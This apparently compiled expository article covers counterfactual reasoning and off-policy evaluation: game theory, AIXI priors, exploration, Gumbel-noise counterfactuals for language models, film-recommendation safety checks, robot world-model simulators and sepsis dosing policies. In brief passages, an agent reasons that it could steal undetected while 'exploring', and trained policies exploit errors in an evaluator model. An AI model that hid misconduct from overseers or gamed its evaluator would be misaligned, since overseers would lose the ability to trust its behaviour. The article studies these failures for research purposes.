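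Whether Bob's plan is rational depends on whether it is judged by his current beliefs or by those he would hold if he got a turn. He now knows that Ann would continue at her last move, so if he got a turn he should continue too and collect 3. By Aumann's standard, which uses his current beliefs, his plan is therefore irrational. But Bob also knows that Ann will stop immediately. If she continued instead, he would have been wrong about her, and might reasonably wonder whether she would stop at her last move and leave them both with 0. He could then prefer to stop and take 1. By Stalnaker's standard, which uses the beliefs he would hold at that point, both players are rational, this is common knowledge, and the game still ends at the first move.

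Halpern showed that Aumann's and Stalnaker's theorems are both correct, and that the two disagree about what "if the player were to reach this point, they would be rational there" means. Aumann judges the player's choice at that point by the beliefs they have at the start of the game, while Stalnaker judges it by the beliefs they would have after reaching the point. In Halpern's model, Stalnaker's version also leads to backward induction if reaching an unexpected point never makes a player consider new possibilities for how the game will continue.

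According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view by 2012 was that players should keep believing in each other's rationality until something contradicts it. Bob would then look for a rational explanation of Ann's surprising move, for example that she expected him to continue, and would continue himself. This is a reasonable way to revise beliefs, but Bob gets no chance to check it if Ann stops at her first move.

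### An ideal learner that never finds out

Unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem either. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives each a starting probability (together, these are its prior) and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. The paper shows that an unlucky prior can make AIXI follow almost any given policy.

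Let $\pi$ be any policy that a computer could carry out, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments. Leike and Hutter define a further environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives zero reward forever. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. It always gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ a probability of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

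Values run from 0 to 1. Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is always 99% sure that any departure leads to disaster, and it will keep following a policy that earns only 2% of the possible reward.

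Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It shows that no guarantee of good behavior for AIXI holds for every prior. They designed it to cause trouble, so it doesn't show that a sensibly chosen prior would cause the same trouble. A system that only makes predictions is less vulnerable to a bad prior, because it receives the data whatever it predicts, and the prior causes only a limited number of extra errors. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a dogmatic prior differently, by pairing every environment with a much more probable variant that punishes departures from a given policy.

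*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, about one pick in a hundred would come from the ordinary mixture, so the agent would eventually depart from $\pi$. A single reward after that would prove that the agent was not in $\nu$.

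### Estimates for actions with almost no probability

In the two-bill problem, the expected payoff of an action with probability zero was undefined. If the probability is tiny instead, the calculation gives a number, but it may be meaningless. The expected payoff $U$ of an action $A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[U\,\mathbf{1}_A]}{P(A)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true payoff is 10 and the agent's figure for the top of the fraction is off by 0.001. If it takes the action 10% of the time, the estimate is off by 0.01. If it takes the action once in 10,000 times, the estimate is off by 10, so the action could look worthless or twice as good as it is.

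Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, have the same problem. They assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including claims about what the agent's own program will do. The probabilities work like market prices, set so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Traders correct a wrong price because they can profit from it. But a bet on what would follow from an action is effectively called off if the agent doesn't take that action. If the agent almost never takes it, traders have almost nothing to gain by correcting a bad estimate, and that estimate can keep the agent from ever taking the action.

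Forced exploration addresses this, and it also blocks the spurious proof in the two-bill problem. With a constant 1% chance of taking an action, the agent would try it about ten times in 1,000 decisions. Designers often reduce the rate over time, since each experiment may turn out worse than the agent's usual choice. If the probability at decision $t$ is $1/t$, the agent can expect about 14 tries in the first million decisions, and the number keeps growing. If it is $1/t^2$, the agent can expect fewer than two tries ever.

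Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that even an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ may miss effects that show up more and more rarely. For example, if an action has a special effect only at decisions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will try it at only one of those decisions on average, even if it runs forever.

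The agent also must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, *Embedded Agency* explains, the agent could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One suggested rule is for the agent to do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

### Random actions and regular policies

An action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a matter of policy. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only when exploring at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent could conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole whenever it could, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

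The farmer and the ruler show that this can happen without anyone reading source code. War breaks out at random, so the wartime tax works like an experiment, and the records correctly show that an occasional high tax brings in 4. But the farmer plants because the high tax is only occasional. More data of the same kind would make the adviser more confident in the wrong recommendation. Random trials therefore give the right answer about a policy only if other people respond to each action separately rather than to the policy behind it.

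### Mistakes that are permanent

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and study agents that are asymptotically optimal. In the strong version, this means that in any computable environment, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap can satisfy this definition, because it can do no better from there.

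An asymptotically optimal agent provably has to try every sequence of actions again and again, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence after a limited number of times. Some computable environment would fit everything the agent has seen but give it the maximum reward forever after one more try. In that environment, the agent would never make that try, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The proof assumes that the agent's actual environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever.

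If one of the things it keeps trying has at least a probability $\delta$ of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most

$$(1-\delta)^n.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a thousand, this is about 37% after 1,000 tries and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. A slightly weaker form of the result applies to Thompson sampling, the method that would free AIXI from a dogmatic prior.

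The theorem gives no timescale, and it applies only to agents that must eventually succeed in every computable environment. An agent can avoid the result by giving up that goal and accepting that it may stay wrong about some actions. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to sometimes stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will always give 0.

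At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile because it has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for not trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, it assigns about 99% probability to the action never giving reward. The expected value of another try is then less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. If the action started giving reward at step 101, the agent would never observe the change and would miss half of the available reward from then on.

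An alternative agent, called Mentee, explores by letting a mentor choose the action. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment where mistakes could be permanent, it did better than both existing asymptotically optimal agents and its own weak mentor.

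The mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues note that in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger. If the mentor avoids a harmless action for the same reason, that action would go untried during exploration, and a false belief that it is dangerous could last. The same can happen under pessimism when an algorithm learns from fixed records.

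## Why "what would the model have said" may have no single answer

A tester can run a language model on any prompt. If a model refuses a request and its developer wonders whether it would have refused a different wording, the developer can try that wording. But language models normally draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Running the new wording many times shows how often the model refuses it, which answers an intervention question. It doesn't answer the counterfactual question of what the model would have said on that one occasion, because that depends on how the random draws would have come out.

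### Matched and opposite draws

Suppose the model refuses half the time under prompt A and half the time under prompt B, and that a coin toss decides each response. The toss could affect the two prompts in the same way or in opposite ways:

| Coin | Response to A | Response to B, matched draws | Response to B, opposite draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| Tails | Complies | Complies | Refuses |

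Changing the prompt never changes the response if the draws are matched, and always changes it if they are opposite. In both cases the model refuses each prompt half the time. Because a tester sees only one response per toss, they couldn't tell the two cases apart even with a million samples from each prompt. If the model has just refused prompt A, the chance that it would have refused prompt B could be 0%, 100% or anything in between. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) uses a similar example. Similarly, identical trial results from the imaginary clinics were compatible with different answers about an individual patient.

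The answer is less uncertain when the rates are more extreme. If the model refuses both prompts 99% of the time, it complies with B on only 1% of draws, so at least about 99% of its refusals under A would also have been refusals under B.

### Adding noise and reusing it

Researchers usually get a single answer by assuming a particular link between the draws, based on a random quantity called Gumbel noise. Let $p_j$ be the probability of token $j$ under the original prompt and $p'_j$ its probability under the new one.

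1. Describe sampling as a contest. Each token gets a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1, which becomes the noise $g_j = -\ln(-\ln u_j)$. The token with the largest $\ln p_j + g_j$ wins. With this kind of noise, token $j$ wins with probability exactly $p_j$.
2. Infer the noise from what the model said. Draw many random sets of noise and keep only those that would have produced the observed token.
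3. Add the kept noise to $\ln p'_j$ and see which token wins now.

For a whole response, the method repeats this at each position. In the following example, the model makes a single choice. It refuses prompt A with probability 0.6 and prompt B with probability 0.3.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Log probability under A, plus noise | −0.51 + 0.20 = **−0.31** | −0.92 + 0.30 = −0.62 |
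| Log probability under B, plus noise | −1.20 + 0.20 = −1.00 | −0.36 + 0.30 = **−0.06** |

With this noise, the model refuses A and would have complied with B. Other noise also fits the refusal of A, and some of it makes the model refuse B too. Averaged over all the noise that fits, the chance that it refuses B is 0.3/0.6, or one half. If the model had complied with A, it would certainly have complied with B. When the model refuses each prompt half the time, the same noise always gives the same response to both, so the method picks the matched draws.

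### An assumption that data cannot test

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced this use of Gumbel noise to judge treatment policies case by case. They tested it on a simulator of sepsis care, with blood glucose and diabetes deliberately left out of the records. A new policy looked better than the one that had produced the records, although it was much worse, and the counterfactual estimate of its average reward was also too optimistic. But the method identified the patients who had died and whom the new policy would supposedly have saved, about 10% of all cases. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, a mistake that a doctor reading the chart could have spotted.

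Their justification for Gumbel noise is a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ happened, then outcome $j$ could have happened instead only if the change raised $j$'s probability by a larger factor than $i$'s:

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

They give an example with four possible outcomes, of which the second happened:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
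| Probability under the action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

One way of drawing outcomes with these probabilities implies that the alternative would have led to outcome 3. This seems odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Another way, with the same probabilities, implies outcome 4. Stability rules out outcome 3, and in the refusal example it rules out the opposite draws. But Oberst and Sontag point out that no data can distinguish between the two ways of drawing, so stability is an assumption about which answers are reasonable.

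Stability doesn't always give reasonable answers. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a treatment that changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from 20%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 20% and 60%. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes a patient worse. Stability still allows a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment to have a bad outcome with it, because the probability of "better" fell while the probability of "bad" stayed the same.

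Haugh and Singal also showed that mechanisms other than Gumbel noise satisfy stability. They recommend calculating the range of answers over all mechanisms that fit, which is partial identification again. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), such ranges often run from 0 to 1 unless the analyst adds assumptions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and includes bounds for the Gumbel method as one case.

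### Replaying a language model's noise

Two groups applied the method to language models at about the same time. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at each token, so they can reproduce the noise exactly and skip the inference step. In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With fresh noise, the new story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. The new name had altered the model's probabilities enough to change the ending.

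Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer the noise from existing text and use it to study changes to the model. They edited a model so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then used the inferred noise to regenerate sentences unrelated to the Louvre. These sentences should have stayed the same if the edit had affected only that fact, but typically only about the first half of a sentence did. When they shifted another model's internal representations from male to female, a professor who had taught marketing became one who taught early childhood education. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise mainly by precedent, since models of human choice have long compared noisy options in a similar way.

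Later work includes *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of student writing. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the method to a language model that controls an outside system and gives that system its own noise.

### Words or meanings

Each noise value is tied to a position in the text. If the new response has one extra word near the beginning, the noise that helped choose the thirtieth word now helps choose a word at a different point in the sentence. Once the two texts have diverged, it isn't clear why we should learn anything from reusing the noise.

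*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a text adventure game. A model meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise from the first choice makes "2" more likely in the second, so cautiously hiding from the bear counts as evidence that the model would have recklessly faced the lion.

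They propose holding the meaning of the action fixed instead. Their method labels the observed action, in this case as cautious, and infers noise for the label rather than for the words. Given that noise, it works out which labels are likely in the new situation, then uses the model's own probabilities to sample actions that fit those labels. This requires only ordinary access to the model but takes many samples.

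Pona and colleagues repeated the male-to-female change on 250 short biographies. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method, compared with 40% when they reused the noise for words. This shows that the method preserves what it was designed to preserve, but not that its answers are closer to the truth. Ravfogel and colleagues treated changes of profession as a side effect of the intervention, and a method that holds the profession fixed would largely hide them. The user also has to choose which meanings matter. The original ambiguity remains even then, because "refuse" and "comply" are already meanings, and matched and opposite draws both fit the rates of refusing and complying.

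### Drawing again

Beckers argues that the simplest approach is correct, which is to run the model on the new prompt to find out what it might have said. On this view the draw is truly random, so there is no hidden noise to carry over to the new prompt. From the actual run, we learn only how the draw came out under the actual prompt. If the model refused prompt A, the chance that it would have refused prompt B is just its refusal rate under B, which is 50% in the first example.

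The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely under either prompt, and it picked 1. Under counterfactual stability, it would certainly have picked 1 under the other prompt too, whereas according to Beckers the chance is one in a thousand.

One objection is that computers calculate their random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so in principle there is a fact about what the program would have produced. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, even uses the Gumbel method. Beckers replies that such facts depend on irrelevant details. For example, if the seed comes from the clock, what the model would have said depends on the day it was run.

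Beckers's account also has the odd consequence that an identical prompt would have produced the same response, while a prompt that differed by one comma would have produced a completely new draw. People who want the answer to stay close to what happened can add stability to the account as an explicit restriction, without Gumbel noise. But Beckers warns against this when the aim is to explain a response, because that often means finding a small change to the prompt that would have made a large difference, and stability makes such changes harder to find.

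The case for simply sampling again is stronger for language models than for patients, because each token depends on all the text before it and the model carries no other memory between steps. A patient's outcome can reveal something hidden. In Haugh and Singal's example, an insurer wrongly stopped covering a woman's cancer scans and she later died. If she died soon afterwards, her cancer was probably aggressive, so the scans were less likely to have saved her. Beckers accepts that simply sampling again does not carry over directly to such cases. The same caution applies when a language model acts on an outside system with a hidden state.

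### Rates and single incidents

Many safety decisions need only rates. A developer can find out how often a model would leak a password under new instructions, or whether one version does less harm on average than another, without knowing how the draws are linked. The same is true of experiments that edit a prompt and compare how often the model misbehaves.

When models are compared on individual responses, the winner can depend on whether they share the same noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe three models that give the preferred answer to one prompt with probabilities 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, and to another with probabilities 1.00, 0.90 and 0.89. The third model wins the most head-to-head comparisons if each has its own noise, but the first does if they share it. Their average scores are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695 either way. For averages, sharing noise only reduces the number of samples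 needed, by up to 75% in their tests.

The number of people harmed by an update raises the same problem. If the old and new versions each give harmful advice in 2% of conversations, the total doesn't change, but the update might harm nobody new, or it might harm people in a completely different 2% of conversations.

Questions of blame are usually about a single case. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) points out that lawyers commonly ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Suppose a model leaked a customer's password, and the company had left a warning out of the model's instructions. In tests, the model leaks the password 10% of the time without the warning and 2% with it. However the random draws with and without the warning are related, the warning would have prevented at least 80% of the leaks,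 so it would probably have prevented this one.

If the model still leaks the password 8% of the time with the warning, the leak rates are consistent with any probability from 20% to 100% that the warning would have prevented this leak. The Gumbel method gives 20% if the response is treated as a single choice between leaking and not leaking, while Beckers's approach gives 92%. A court asking whether the warning would more likely than not have prevented the leak would get a no from the first method and a yes from the second, and more samples from the model could not settle which is right.

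## Testing the estimators where the true answer is known

Researchers can check a policy's average value by running the policy, whereas more samples could not show whether a warning would have prevented one particular leak. They can therefore test an estimator by recording a logging policy's decisions, using the records to estimate a target policy's value, then running the target policy and comparing the result with the estimate.

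Off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid running unsafe policies, so most of these tests use simulators. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that a test needs the outcomes of actions nobody took, which ordinary records lack. The main alternative to a simulator is data from a system that chose its actions at random, such as the Yahoo front page in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small simulation in which a program decides each period whether to give a family an extra visit. The logging policy visits the neediest of five groups 60% of the time and the least needy 20%. The target policy visits the two neediest groups 90% of the time and the other three 10%. Because there are only five groups, researchers can calculate the target policy's true value exactly by working backward from the last period. They apply seven estimators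 to each of 500 simulated sets of records.

Repetition shows how much of an estimator's error is bias and how much is variance:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A hospital has only one set of records, so it could not separate the two even if it learned the true value.

Around 2020, Cameron Voloshin and colleagues published a collection of such tests for sequences of decisions, as did Justin Fu and colleagues. Researchers still use Fu's collection, which has eleven target policies for each environment. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) ran each target policy 1,024 times, for up to 1,000 steps each time, to get the reference values.

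### Passing unsafe policies and rejecting safe ones

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* measured how often a company would make the wrong decision with film recommendation policies, which an average error does not show. For the simulator, a neural network learned from about a million real ratings to predict whether a user would give a film the top rating, and the researchers treated its predictions as the true probabilities. The logging policies could recommend 800 films but none of 200 new ones.

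The seven logging policies ranged from poor (65% of the best possible value) to nearly optimal (94%). The researchers trained new policies on the logging policies' records in two ways, one using an outcome model's predictions and the other using a version of Conservative Q-Learning, the pessimistic method. With 30 runs for each logging policy, each training method produced 210 policies. The researchers then used the estimators to evaluate these policies from 50,000 fresh records. A policy passed if its estimated value was higher than the logging policy's recorded average.

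The written description of this test defines an unsafe policy as one that does no better than the logging policy. But the reported error rates match the definition used in the rest of the study, which counts a policy as unsafe if its true value is below 95% of the logging policy's. By that definition, 83 of the policies trained on predictions and 47 of the policies with pessimistic training were unsafe.

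| Estimator | Trained on predictions: unsafe policies passed | Trained on predictions: safe policies rejected | Pessimistic training: unsafe policies passed | Pessimistic training: safe policies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.7% |
| Importance weighting | 9.6% | 78.0% | 31.9% | 41.7% |
| Doubly robust | 72.3% | 18.9% | 46.8% | 20.9% |

The outcome model passed all 210 policies trained on predictions, so using it was no better than not checking. It had no data on the new films and rated them about as highly as the familiar ones. Its ratings of the new films were too high when the logging policy was good, because the familiar films in that policy's records were then better than the new ones. A policy that learns to pick the films such a model rates highly will pick many overrated ones, and a similar model will then rate the policy highly. Of the 83 unsafe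 policies, 81 came from the records of the three best logging policies.

Pessimistic training failed in the opposite situation, when the logging policy was poor or middling. The pessimistic model underrated the new films and was overconfident about mediocre familiar ones, so the trained policy kept recommending the familiar ones.

Importance weighting counts the new films as earning nothing, so a good policy that often recommends them gets a low estimate and fails. It rejected 174 of the 210 policies trained on predictions, including 99 of the 127 safe ones. It also passed some unsafe policies, because a few records with large weights can by chance raise a bad policy's estimate above the passing threshold.

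The doubly robust estimator corrects the outcome model wherever there are records, but for new films it has only the model's prediction. Of the policies trained on predictions, 163 passed its check, and 37% of those were unsafe. Accepting every policy without a check would have made that share 40%.

These checks used the estimates with no margin for error. When the researchers built the 2015 lower bound into training, none of 210 policies fell below the 95% line. In a harder test based on document labels, all 180 policies from the two ordinary training methods were unsafe, while none of the 90 trained with the lower bound were. But the safer film policies hardly ever recommended new films, even when the logging policy was worse than choosing at random.

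A version that deploys up to five policies in turn, learning from the new records each time, recommended new items more often. In the film test, 5 of its 210 policies fell below the line. Its rule limits only the average over all deployments, so good early results can make up for a bad later policy. This would be hard to justify if a bad policy could injure people, though it may be acceptable when the outcome is clicks.

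### Using records from elsewhere

Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, look for the missing data elsewhere. A hospital that has never used a drug may be able to get records from hospitals that have. The same approach can help with deterministic logging, where the logging policy always takes the same action in a given situation.

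The method groups the target hospital with similar ones, pools their records, and reweights them to fit the target hospital's patients and the new policy's choices. An outcome model accounts for differences between hospitals. For the estimate to be unbiased, the pooled records must cover every action the new policy might take in every situation. The model's predicted gap between the target hospital and each similar one must also equal the true gap in average outcomes for every situation and action. The predictions themselves can be too high or too low, as long as the error for a given situation and action is the same at every hospital in the group.

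Suppose the model predicts that a drug cures 55% of patients at hospital B, which has used it, and 50% at hospital A, which has not. If B's records show 60%, the method adds five points to the prediction for A and estimates 55%. The estimate is correct if the true gap between the hospitals matches the predicted five points. If B's staff are much better at using the drug and the true rate at A is 40%, the estimate is still 55%, and A has no records that would reveal the mistake. Natsubori and colleagues do not expect the condition to hold in practice.

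One test of the method used KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app that records how 1,411 users responded to almost all of 3,327 videos, so the true result of nearly any recommendation is known. The test used 30 of the videos and ten groups with different mixes of users and different logging policies. As the share of new videos in the target group rose from 0 to 80%, estimators that used only that group's records became more biased. Pooling the records of all ten groups gave a large bias throughout. The new method was the most accurate in each case. With an average of one record per video from the target group, its mean squared error was about a seventh of the next best method's.

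But each user's average response to a given video was the same in every group, so the test left out the kind of difference between hospitals A and B that would mislead the method.

### Learned simulators for robots

Importance weights become unmanageable over the long sequences of decisions that robots make. Many researchers now test robot policies in world models, which are neural networks that generate the video a robot's cameras would record after each action. The policy reacts to the generated video as if it were real, and a person or another AI model judges whether it completed the task. World models are appealing because real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. But a world model is an outcome model for sequences, so it can be biased in the same ways as other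 outcome models.

Google DeepMind tried this with a version of its video generator Veo and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tests eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose and fell with them.

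To test unfamiliar scenes, the team edited images to add a colored cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an object the robot had never handled, then built matching scenes in the lab. For the best policy, the simulator ranked these changes by difficulty almost correctly. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but it was calculated from only a handful of conditions. The policies were hard to rank on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly. The generated videos suggest one reason for the poor results, since they show the robot reaching for a banana when told to move an unfamiliar brush.

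The team also generated hazardous scenes. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with props, so the simulator can reveal real hazards. But the study doesn't report how many hazards the simulator missed, or how many it showed that would not occur in reality. Finding no hazards in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe. The simulated episodes also lasted only eight seconds, and in one of them an object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling another.

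### How closely world models agree with real trials

Other papers report similar or closer agreement. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found 0.98 for six policies in 540 real trials. However, the world model behind the 0.98 figure received each policy's recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to the generated video, and a developer could not test a policy this way before running it.

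*PrimeSim* (2026) used a conventional physics simulator as the reference instead of a real robot. Its world model ranked eight policies in the right order, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The policies' true success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, and policies that differ this much are easier to rank.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement when it compared seven world models with a reference simulator on 20 simulated tasks, with five policies per task. The best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, and the worst model's had −0.31. Rerunning the simulator gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

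The errors go in both directions. Veo's success rates were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although that comparison had only five real trials per task and policy. So a developer can't correct the estimates by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Realistic video is also an unreliable guide. Ma and colleagues analyzed 324,000 simulated segments and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over long episodes mattered more than looking realistic.

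Zhang and colleagues also studied small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. They found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured each difference again with fresh trials. The seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons, which made the policies look more robust than they were. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

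### Why simulated failures are unreliable

Robot training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Suppose that whenever a cup appears in the data, the robot grips it firmly and lifts it. A world model that ignores the robot's actions and always shows the cup rising would fit this data perfectly. So would a model that correctly shows a loose grip dropping the cup. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument for data with only one action per situation. The maintenance program that never deleted a file presents the same problem.

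*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of world models on actions that should fail, for instance because the robot lets go too early. All of them sometimes showed success instead. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised one model's score on ordinary tasks from 14 to 92 out of 100, but lowered its score for correctly showing failure from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger version of the model scored only 12.8 on failures, with or without the extra training.

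Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful demonstrations and executed the altered actions to see which failed. A world model with standard training scored about 80% of 484 confirmed failures as successes and was no better than chance at telling failures from successes. But a model fine-tuned only on successes can still predict some failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows realistic examples from such a model, such as a gripper stopping short of its target, though they don't show how often the model gets failures right.

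The problem can get worse when developers use a world model to train or choose policies. A survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), warns that a policy optimized in a world model may exploit the model's errors, such as predicted contact between objects that would not touch in reality. The film policies benefited similarly when they recommended films that the outcome model overrated.

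Training on failures can make the estimates more accurate. When Xu and colleagues added the executed actions to the training data, the share of failures that the model scored as successes fell to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. On a real robot arm, the share fell from 90% to 33%. *DreamTrue* (2026), which also uses counterfactual training, cut the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

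The model learned to separate successes from failures much better from altered demonstrations than from the same number of a policy's ordinary failures, probably because an altered demonstration shows a different action in the same situation. Scoring fewer failures as successes is useful only if the model still recognizes successes. On one group of tasks, the retrained model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored 99% of successes as failures.

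This kind of training requires someone to execute the failing actions and record what happens, which is practical for dropped cups but not for a gripper closing on a person's hand.

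## Treatment policies judged from intensive-care records

Doctors can't withhold treatment from critically ill patients just to see what happens, so a program that learns how to treat them usually has to learn from records of ordinary care. The best-documented case is sepsis treatment, which Bennett and colleagues studied in a simulator.

Besides treating the infection, doctors support a septic patient's blood pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The best doses are unknown. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi, Aldo Faisal and others published the AI Clinician, a system that learned a dosing policy from hospital records.

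Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from its released code. The system divides each patient's stay into at most 20 four-hour steps. At each step, it assigns the patient's measurements to one of 750 groups and treats each group as one situation. Fluids and vasopressors have five dose levels each, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end and is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The developers' evidence that the learned policy was better than the doctors' came from off-policy evaluation.

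### Unstable policies and impossible survival rates

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined how far such evidence can be trusted. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal were among the co-authors. The study used records of 19,275 patients and tested policies learned in the same way as the AI Clinician, but not the published AI Clinician itself.

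The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment with death. The records also contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so they provided no evidence against leaving such patients untreated. A pessimistic algorithm would have assigned that option a lower value because there was so little data on it.

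In another experiment, the program could decide only when to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

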